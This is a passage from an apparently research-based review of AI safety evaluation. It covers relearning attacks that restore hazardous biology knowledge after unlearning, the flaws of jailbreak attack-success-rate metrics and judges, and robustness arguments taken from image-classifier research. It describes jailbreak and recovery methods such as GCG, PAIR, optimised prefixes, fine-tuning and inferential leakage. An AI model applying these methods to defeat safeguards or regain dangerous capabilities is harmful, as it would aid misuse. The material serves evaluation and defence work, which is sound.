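A score under one of these threat models is weak evidence about the other. O'Brien and colleagues compared two safeguards on models with 6.9 billion parameters: filtering hazardous text out of the training data, and circuit breaking, which changes a trained model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Circuit breaking did better against prompts that contained 16 worked examples. It also stopped models from answering hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which filtering did not. But when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models scored no higher than before. An evaluator who had tested only with prompts might have chosen circuit breaking for an open-weight release,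 where ordinary retraining by a well-meaning company could undo it.

### Recovery after five or ten examples

The best-known relearning result dates from 2024. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a language model called Zephyr-7B that had undergone unlearning with RMU, then a leading method. Zephyr scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 29.9 per cent afterwards. After further training on five examples from the forget set, it scored 62.4 per cent. It had regained 94 per cent of the lost points:

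(62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 0.94

Ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the hazardous material, brought the score to 61.6 per cent. With 1,000 such examples, every method tested lost its effect completely. Ordinary training to refuse hazardous questions was one of those methods, so unlearning seemed to offer little extra protection against retraining.

Łucki and colleagues accept that any model can relearn a subject with enough training, but they take the speed at which the knowledge returned as evidence that RMU had hidden it. They also recovered the knowledge without retraining. Removing certain directions from the model's activations as it ran raised the score to 64.7 per cent, and deleting 0.9 per cent of its parameters raised it to 54.0 per cent. Placing an optimised prefix of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) before each question raised it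 to 53.9 per cent.

These results don't contradict everything RMU's designers claimed. The designers assumed an attacker who could only query the model, and they reported themselves that fine-tuning on the whole forget set restored the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge the difference in threat models, but argue that resistance to people who have the model's parameters becomes more important as open-weight models improve.

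Hu and colleagues tried to distinguish relearning from new learning by retraining models on data that did not contain the answers. In one experiment they made a model forget text from the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could again name Hermione Granger when asked about her. In a similar test with TOFU's fictitious authors, the model recovered book titles that the retraining data never mentioned. Success rates in both tests exceeded 70 per cent after light unlearning but fell with heavier unlearning.

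### The test may teach the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues replied in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that a recovery test can itself add information to a model. If so, a high score after the test does not show that the model had the knowledge before. They attribute the 62.4 per cent figure to five retain-set examples, but the original paper's table gives it for the forget set. The mistake affects their argument little, because ten retain-set examples had almost the same effect.

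Their first argument is an estimate of how much information a prompt can hold. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. WMDP has nearly 1,300 biology questions, and the optimised prefix got about 55 per cent of them right:

information needed ≈ 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the prefix can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits:

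information available ≈ 100 × 15 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix therefore has room for the answers it appeared to recover. The estimate slightly overstates the bits needed, because a model can guess some answers correctly. A model that was given 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 55 per cent, and those answers need only about 1,040 bits. But having room for the answers does not show that the prefix contains them. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on six questions, so the search never used the answers to the others.

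Feng and colleagues set out to show that a prompt can carry answers. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers. They used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a prefix, then gave it to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. It is plausible that the prefix injected answers, but it may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had or handle the multiple-choice format.

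In another experiment, Feng and colleagues turned TOFU's material on fictitious authors into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author. They trained a model released before TOFU existed on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on unseen ones. Facts about one invented person should not help with questions about another, yet accuracy rose significantly. The model had probably learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A relearning test on the same material could produce a similar rise and make successful unlearning look like failure. The experiment is most convincing if no author appears in both the training and test questions.

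The results also depend on the format of the questions. With the optimised prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four letters. It scored 26.3 per cent when it wrote out its answers, about what guessing would give on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning restored the original scores when they compared letters, but often did not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the material used for unlearning, so an evaluator who uses another format may underestimate how easily the knowledge returns.

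Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. They suggest that evaluators set and publish an "injection budget", although they admit their own ways of measuring it are rough. *Downstream task awareness* means testing the model in the ways people will use it, including open-ended answers, and reporting how much knowledge leaks in each format. They conclude that existing tests can both overstate and understate the success of unlearning, but they do not claim that the unlearned models were safe.

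### Separating recall from learning

Some of the 2024 results are hard to attribute to teaching. Deleting under 1 per cent of the RMU model's parameters raised its score by 24 points, and deletion can hardly add facts about viruses. The objection about format still applies, because Łucki and colleagues compared only the answer letters.

The Wikipedia experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is a better control. They gave the same further training to models safeguarded by circuit breaking and to filtered models, which had never seen most of the hazardous text. If the Wikipedia articles had taught the answers or how to take the test, the filtered models should have improved too. They did not, so the recovered scores must have come mostly from knowledge that circuit breaking had left in place. The experiment did not include RMU, but RMU also works by disrupting activations.

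O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored badly because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained one on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that might teach the relevant biology. Its score and the unfiltered model's both rose by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

Another of their experiments supports Feng and colleagues. The researchers trained models on biology papers they had rewritten to be false, expecting this to make hazardous knowledge harder to acquire, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that biological language alone helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. An evaluator who retrains a model on biology texts could see a similar rise and mistake it for the return of hazardous knowledge.

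### Newer benchmarks disagree about which methods work

A later study, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), applied twelve unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the results on the WMDP questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of written answers that contained the correct fact was 0.70 for the original model, 0.16 for RMU and 0.02 for another method, NPO, although the two methods had similar multiple-choice scores. But the NPO model often wrote gibberish and had become much worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems, so its lower score does not necessarily make NPO the better safeguard.

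Fan and colleagues then compared two kinds of retraining. One used 100 steps (updates to the parameters) on the forget set, with four examples per step. The other used 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics, with 32 examples per step. Retraining on the forget set restored more knowledge overall. Methods like NPO generally resisted it better than methods like RMU, but after retraining on unrelated tasks, NPO did worse than RMU on the multiple-choice test. A claim that a method resists relearning therefore needs to specify the retraining data. Resistance to optimised prompts was more closely related to resistance to retraining on the forget set than to resistance to retraining on unrelated tasks.

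The choice of prompt also affects how much knowledge seems to remain. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. The model scored 0.57 when asked directly, 0.78 when told to act as a completely obedient agent, and 0.56 with an optimised prompt, which takes far more work. An evaluator who tried only the optimised prompt would have concluded that the model retained no more knowledge than direct questions had revealed.

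In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 19 unlearning methods could remove names and contact details found in company emails from a model. They describe the share recovered by fine-tuning as unstable and sensitive to the examples used. Although they studied personal data, safety evaluators have the same reason to repeat a test with several samples.

### Models that never saw the text

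Filtering hazardous text before training avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, as long as the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of about 6,000 technical terms to find documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 10 per cent of the training documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On the WMDP questions that are hard to answer by shortcuts, the filtered model scored 34.7 per cent and the unfiltered one 43.2 per cent. The filtered model scored at about chance when it was not shown the answer options.

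They then trained the filtered models on WMDP's collection of biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout. By their count, earlier comparable studies had trained for at most 3,000 steps, often far fewer. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within several hundred steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the filtered model as ten times more robust than the best of those safeguards.

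Three hundred million tokens is still a small amount of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They base this on one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, which they price at about $50. But they treat the run's 10,000 steps as enough for recovery, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that much training. The $50 is therefore the cost of running the attack, and full recovery could cost more.

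Maiwald and colleagues have firmer evidence from their own models, which predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly any worse at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed families then restored performance. Fine-tuning the largest model, with three billion parameters, took the most computing, which cost $47 to $79.

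In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and, during that training, periodically trained them to do worse on some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the combined treatment. The advantage grew with model size, from about three times at the smallest size to 20 at the largest.

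| Study | Safeguard | Data for further training | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU | Forget set | 5 examples | 62.4% on WMDP biology, against 64.4% originally |
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU | Retain set | 10 examples | 61.6% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | WMDP biology papers | 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance throughout |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering of viral proteins | The removed proteins | $47–79 of computing | Full recovery in the largest model |
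| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering | Medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering, then RMU | Medical papers | 0.15 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering with suppression during training | Medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |

Budgets from different studies are not directly comparable. Filtering appears to resist 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. The first study measured answers to exam questions, while the second measured how well a much smaller model predicted the next word of a medical paper. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. Comparing safeguards within one study is more reliable because the model size, data and criterion for success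 are the same.

### What a stated budget supports

Evaluators use relearning tests to find out whether unlearning removed the knowledge and to estimate how hard it would be for someone to give the model the ability. Minimal information injection is the right principle for judging removal, so evaluators need to retrain the model on data that doesn't contain the answers and, ideally, give the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If only the unlearned model can then answer, the knowledge was still there.

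An evaluator who withholds good data to avoid teaching the model would underestimate what someone misusing an open-weight model could do, because that person does not care whether training revives old knowledge or adds new knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on exactly the proteins they had removed. That would be poor evidence about hidden knowledge, but it is a fair test of whether filtering stops someone who has the data. Downstream tasks matter both for detecting hidden knowledge and for estimating the effort needed to restore a capability, since a model that can only pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test is of little use to an attacker.

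Access to data may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand for little more money. But WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. A budget stated only in steps or dollars of computing omits the difficulty of getting data.

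A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed to recover removed knowledge, because anyone with the same data and skill could repeat it. When an attack fails, a different learning rate or better data might still succeed, so the failure doesn't set a lower limit. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how badly their models could behave. A developer could fairly report that a model withstood training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers under the settings tested, but not that the removed knowledge is impossible to recover.

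Neither result shows how much the model would help someone make a weapon. A relearning test alone also does not cover attackers who supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer, all of their safeguards failed, including filtering and circuit breaking used together.

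## What does an attack success rate say about misuse?

Most people who might misuse a hosted model can only send it text, so they need a jailbreak if the model refuses their request. Evaluators usually measure how well jailbreaks work with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Success rates were already common in research on image classifiers, where a success was a wrong label, but people can disagree about whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded.

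### From wrong labels to harmful answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported a 97 per cent "adversarial success rate" against an image classifier in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changing about 4 per cent of each image's features on average. People still recognised the altered images, but the classifier assigned the wrong labels that the researchers had chosen. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) also defines a rate for attackers who will accept any wrong label. To calculate either rate, the evaluator only has to compare two labels.

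*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported success rates against chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A chatbot's reply has no correct label to compare it with. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows the earlier paper's scoring method, lists phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". An attack counts as successful if the reply contains none of them. Gibberish is therefore scored as a success, and working instructions are scored as a failure if they come with a warning that they are illegal.

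Researchers have since largely replaced phrase lists with language models that act as judges. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, consider this circular, because one language model decides what "harmful" means for another. If a developer also filters replies with a model that resembles the judge, the defence can score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful replies that the judge misses. Human judges without expertise cannot easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, either.

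Many researchers don't define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the model they used as a judge to determine what was harmful.

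### A share of goals

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition as a formula. For n goals, with up to K responses to each:

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is a goal, such as obtaining a phishing email, and yᵢₜ is the model's response on attempt t. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracket is 1 if J returns 1 for any response to that goal, so one success in K attempts counts as much as K successes.

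Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success rate" (ASR) misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that work, while the rate measures the share of goals achieved. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and the judge accepts one response for each of 80 goals and none for the other 20. The ASR is 80 per cent, although only 80 of the 5,000 attempts, or 1.6 per cent, succeeded.

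Researchers also combine results from different jailbreaks in different ways. Suppose one jailbreak achieves five of ten goals and another achieves the other five. The best single jailbreak scores 50 per cent, but the combined score is 100 per cent if a goal counts when either jailbreak achieves it. Researchers have called both calculations "Top-1". The single-jailbreak score is the better guide to whether a universal jailbreak exists, while the combined score describes what an attacker can achieve by trying several methods. A rate also tends to be higher if the evaluator measures it on the goals used to design the jailbreak.

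Even success rates in the same table can follow different counting rules. Google's PaLM-2 gave different replies from run to run, so Zou and colleagues checked eight of them and counted a success if any complied.

### A threat model for jailbreaks

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that evaluators start from a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts. The success criterion, s, specifies which responses to a request are really undesirable. The goal distribution, D, specifies the kinds of harmful request that matter and how common each is. The conditions, C, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as how many attempts they can make. Together these define the true success probability, which for a single attempt is:

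a = Pr[s(response, request) = 1], for requests drawn from D under conditions C

An evaluator cannot observe the probability a directly. The ASR only estimates it, using the judge in place of the success criterion and a list of test requests in place of the goal distribution.

A comparison of two ASRs must meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means the quantities that the two rates estimate are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make each figure more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. *Measurement validity* means each rate accurately estimates its quantity. Whether it does depends on the judge and the test requests.

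### More attempts, higher rates

A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, does not meet the first requirement. It compared two jailbreak methods on a version of the language model Llama 2. The study's own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks its words and scored 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, scored 0.31.

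Huang and colleagues had given their own method 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. GCG got a single response per request once its search had finished. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a method that works only once in a hundred tries:

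1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore do not show which method is better. A fairer test would also allow GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produced at different steps of its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. This can happen when the chance of success spreads across more requests while its average stays the same. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 0.2. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-response rate is still 0.2, but with 49 attempts per request, every request will almost certainly succeed at least once.

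They also tried asking without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and the ASR was 0.83. The requests came from Chu and colleagues' earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, in which the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model and most of the others scored less than 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the result is a good reason to compare any new jailbreak with simple repetition, using the same number of attempts.

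Changing the number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two on a model called Vicuna. At first, DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, scored 32 per cent with one response per goal, while a rewriting method scored 64 per cent with up to 25 attempts. When both had at most five attempts, DeepInception scored 66 per cent and rewriting scored 16 per cent. The number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one.

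A high rate from many attempts can still be informative. Nguyen and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model answered none of 50 plain harmful requests when they asked each one once. When they made 100 attempts per request at an ordinary temperature, their strictest judge accepted at least one answer to half of the requests. An evaluator who tests each request once would miss this weakness. Whether 100 attempts is realistic depends on the attacker, who has to recognise a good answer among many bad ones and may lose access if the provider notices the attempts. An evaluator should choose the number of attempts to match the threat model, or report how the rate grows as that number increases.

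### Errors by the judge

Even if two evaluations use the same number of attempts and the same judge, the judge's mistakes can distort the comparison. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the evaluator collects one response per goal. A share a of the responses are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. The other 1 − a are failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a) of those. Adding the two gives:

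expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The figures in their example imply these error rates:

| System | True success probability | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
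| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge is more inclined to see success in its responses. An evaluator who knows the error rates for each system can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems, but the evaluator needs human labels for responses from each one. Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each system. They cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64 and 36 per cent.

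Repeated attempts magnify false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of just 1 per cent, making independent errors, would wrongly credit an attacker with 39.5 per cent of goals after 50 attempts at each:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395

They also ran eight kinds of attack against three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the results by keyword matching, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that followed StrongREJECT, a published set of instructions for judging how specific and convincing an answer is. These are the average results for four of the attacks:

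| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (automated rephrasing) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. The classifier gave DeepInception and persuasion much lower scores than the StrongREJECT judge did, so it was not simply more lenient. Nobody had validated the StrongREJECT judge with this model, so 2.7 per cent may not be the true rate, but the 96 per cent figure is clearly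 wrong as a measure of harmful answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. One automated judge had already flagged every response as harmful, but by the paper's counts, the human labellers rated only 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for these two counts.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than guessing.

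Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each request, gained the most from these errors. In one comparison it had the highest reported ASR, but it fell to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

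"Coin flip" overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that the first judge considered safe, including most plain refusals. Wan and colleagues tested eight judges on 1,040 responses without this filter, and all eight agreed on 928 of them. But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator considered successful attacks. So although judges are reliable on easy cases, the ASR depends mostly on cases where they disagree when successes are rare.

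In the same experiment, the annotator's labels gave success rates of 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for another, which is no clear difference. One judge gave 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, and a second gave 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, so their rates ranked the two models in opposite orders of safety. The second judge had flagged many refusals, mostly replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depends on the threshold. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3 per cent.

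### Test requests that break no rule

An ASR can also exaggerate danger when the supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Models answered many of them without a jailbreak, with success rates of 0.31 to 0.52 overall and 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

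Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 0.80 against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy, they found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many requests began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to help and then ask for details, without producing any campaign material.

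The experiment with repeated plain requests used the same list, so some of its 0.83 success rate probably comes from legitimate answers. Training a model to lower its score on such a list might only make it refuse more harmless questions.

### What a counted success leaves out

Even if all the requests are harmful and the judge makes no mistakes, the ASR gives every request equal weight. The 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used include one for help with cheating in online exams and one for help with poisoning a water supply. A model that complies with only one of the 50 scores 2 per cent, whichever request it is. The rate also leaves out the effort an attack takes, such as the hours an expert spends finding a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, severity and effort separately, because a single combined score would hide them.

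Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. If attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time for fraud and 20 per cent for weapons, the fraud requests may just have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept such a comparison if both sets of requests represented what real users send. The rates would then describe how often the model complies in practice.

A successful attack may not produce a useful answer. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successes even if the steps would not work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also judged intent and compliance rather than technical accuracy. These criteria are sensible for testing whether a safeguard held, but they do not measure how much the answer would help someone cause harm.

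Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure usefulness without having to grade dangerous answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers against the known solutions. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

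The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the tax is 25 per cent. The tax differed greatly between jailbreaks with similar success rates. Some caused almost no loss, while one reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92 per cent. Its ASR would make that jailbreak look far more useful than it was.

This gap has narrowed as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 per cent for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a jailbreak will make a strong model's answers useless.

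The attacker might also have succeeded without the model. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether someone could have got the same help elsewhere, for example from an internet search. The usual ASR has no baseline to account for this, unlike the adversary's advantage in privacy research. A fact from an encyclopaedia counts as much towards the ASR as the one step that an attacker could not have worked out alone.

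### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A person may not need a jailbreak if they can piece together what they want from several answers that each look harmless. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) distinguishes between two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* tries to learn the answer to a forbidden question, and can make progress with answers that break no rule. An attack success rate based on single responses covers only security adversaries.

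To measure the second, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the conversation. If p₀ is the confidence before and p₁ the confidence after, the *impermissible information leakage* is:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker who learns nothing has a leakage of zero, even if they already knew the answer. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the increase is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. Multiplying by p₁, the final confidence, keeps the score low for attackers who remain almost entirely unsure.

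The researchers tested this with questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from WMDP. They chose questions that a safety filter flagged, and used the same filter to protect a large model. Small language models served as attackers, and either sent the large model related questions that looked innocuous or used PAIR, a jailbreak method. On biology, the average leakage from related questions was 0.95 with one attacker model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for PAIR. The filter also flagged the related questions and their answers less often. The result for chemistry was similar, although the difference was not statistically significant with one attacker model.

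The idea comes from privacy research. Organisations used to anonymise data by removing names, until researchers identified people by combining the remaining details with information from elsewhere. Differential privacy was a response to this, and limits how much any one record can affect the result of an analysis. Glukhov and colleagues argue that checking a model's answers one by one is like removing names, because it ignores what someone can work out by combining the answers.

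The new limit is mathematical, like the one in differential privacy, but it has a different threat model. Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a dataset, while the new limit applies to the answers to dangerous questions. The attacker has existing beliefs and a fixed number of queries. Only gains in confidence about forbidden answers count, because a provider has no reason to worry if a malicious user becomes sure of something harmless.

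If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from each answer below ε, the limit for k separate conversations is:

total leakage ≤ k × ε + a term for the dependence between answers

If the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes, the last term is zero, and with a limit of 0.02 per answer, 50 answers could leak up to 1.0 in total. A safeguard can therefore pass a test on every answer and still let an attacker learn a lot.

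Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that meets the limit by randomly withholding answers. If the worst possible answer would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.02, the model can give a real answer only 4 per cent of the time. Honest users lose just as many answers, and the paper proves that any defence with such a guarantee limits what these users can learn. This loss is probably harder to avoid than in privacy, because an attacker and a student may want the same chemistry, whereas a statistician can often hide one person's record in an average over thousands without losing much accuracy.

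The guarantee also makes demanding assumptions, since a provider would have to specify every forbidden answer, estimate what attackers already believe, and limit how many questions one person can ask across all their accounts. The leakage measure is easier to use in an evaluation, because the evaluator can choose the questions and measure the attacker's confidence directly. Its results still depend on the quality of the questions, and WMDP's questions allow shortcuts. But unlike an ASR, the measure includes a baseline and the effect of combining answers.

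### Where the rate is useful

A single confirmed successful attack refutes a claim that a safeguard always works. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming aims only to find such examples and does not need a rate. If the developer can reproduce the failure, they can investigate and fix it.

ASRs can also reveal large differences between attacks. With each of the eight judges in Wan and colleagues' study, disabling refusal inside a model had a higher ASR than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. An evaluator can be much more confident in a gap that large than in one of two or three points.

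The attack success rate (ASR) comes closest to measuring misuse when the text itself does the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message can be harmful as soon as the model writes it, whereas instructions for a dangerous activity may have to be correct and practical to do harm. If the judge is accurate and the requests are realistic, the ASR for harassment is a fairly direct estimate of how often the model produces harmful material.

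Developers can also use the attack success rate to compare a model before and after a change to its safeguards, as long as they keep the requests and the number of attempts the same and check the judge against human labels on both versions. A lower rate is then good evidence that the change works against the tested attacks. It is much weaker evidence of protection against adaptive attacks, which people design after studying the new safeguard.

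## Does robustness to known or bounded attacks show that a safeguard will hold?

Developers usually argue that a safeguard will resist attack by showing that it stopped a set of known attacks or by proving that it stops every attack within a stated limit. Both approaches come from research on image classifiers, where the limit was on how much an attacker could change a picture.

### Small changes to images

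In the standard test of an image classifier, the attacker has to keep the change to each image within a limit, ε, as measured by a mathematical norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. A typical rule lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The score is:

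robust error = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y] ]

Here f is the classifier, x the image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The inner bracket is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Researchers adopted this test largely because it was easy to measure. Such a small change should not alter what a picture shows, so the original label still applies and a computer can mark the answer without anyone checking the image. The attacker's search is also easy to automate, because the classifier's gradients show which changes increase its error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recall that the researchers who introduced the metric meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best defences optimised the metric directly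 and did not seem to resist other kinds of attack.

Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Someone who can submit any image can also submit a slightly altered one, so a classifier fooled by small changes is not safe from that person. Larger changes may still fool a classifier that resists small ones.

### What real attackers can do

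Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes small. They sorted attackers by what they could submit and looked for an example of each kind:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given item with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
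| Anything that would not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that contains a required message or function | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

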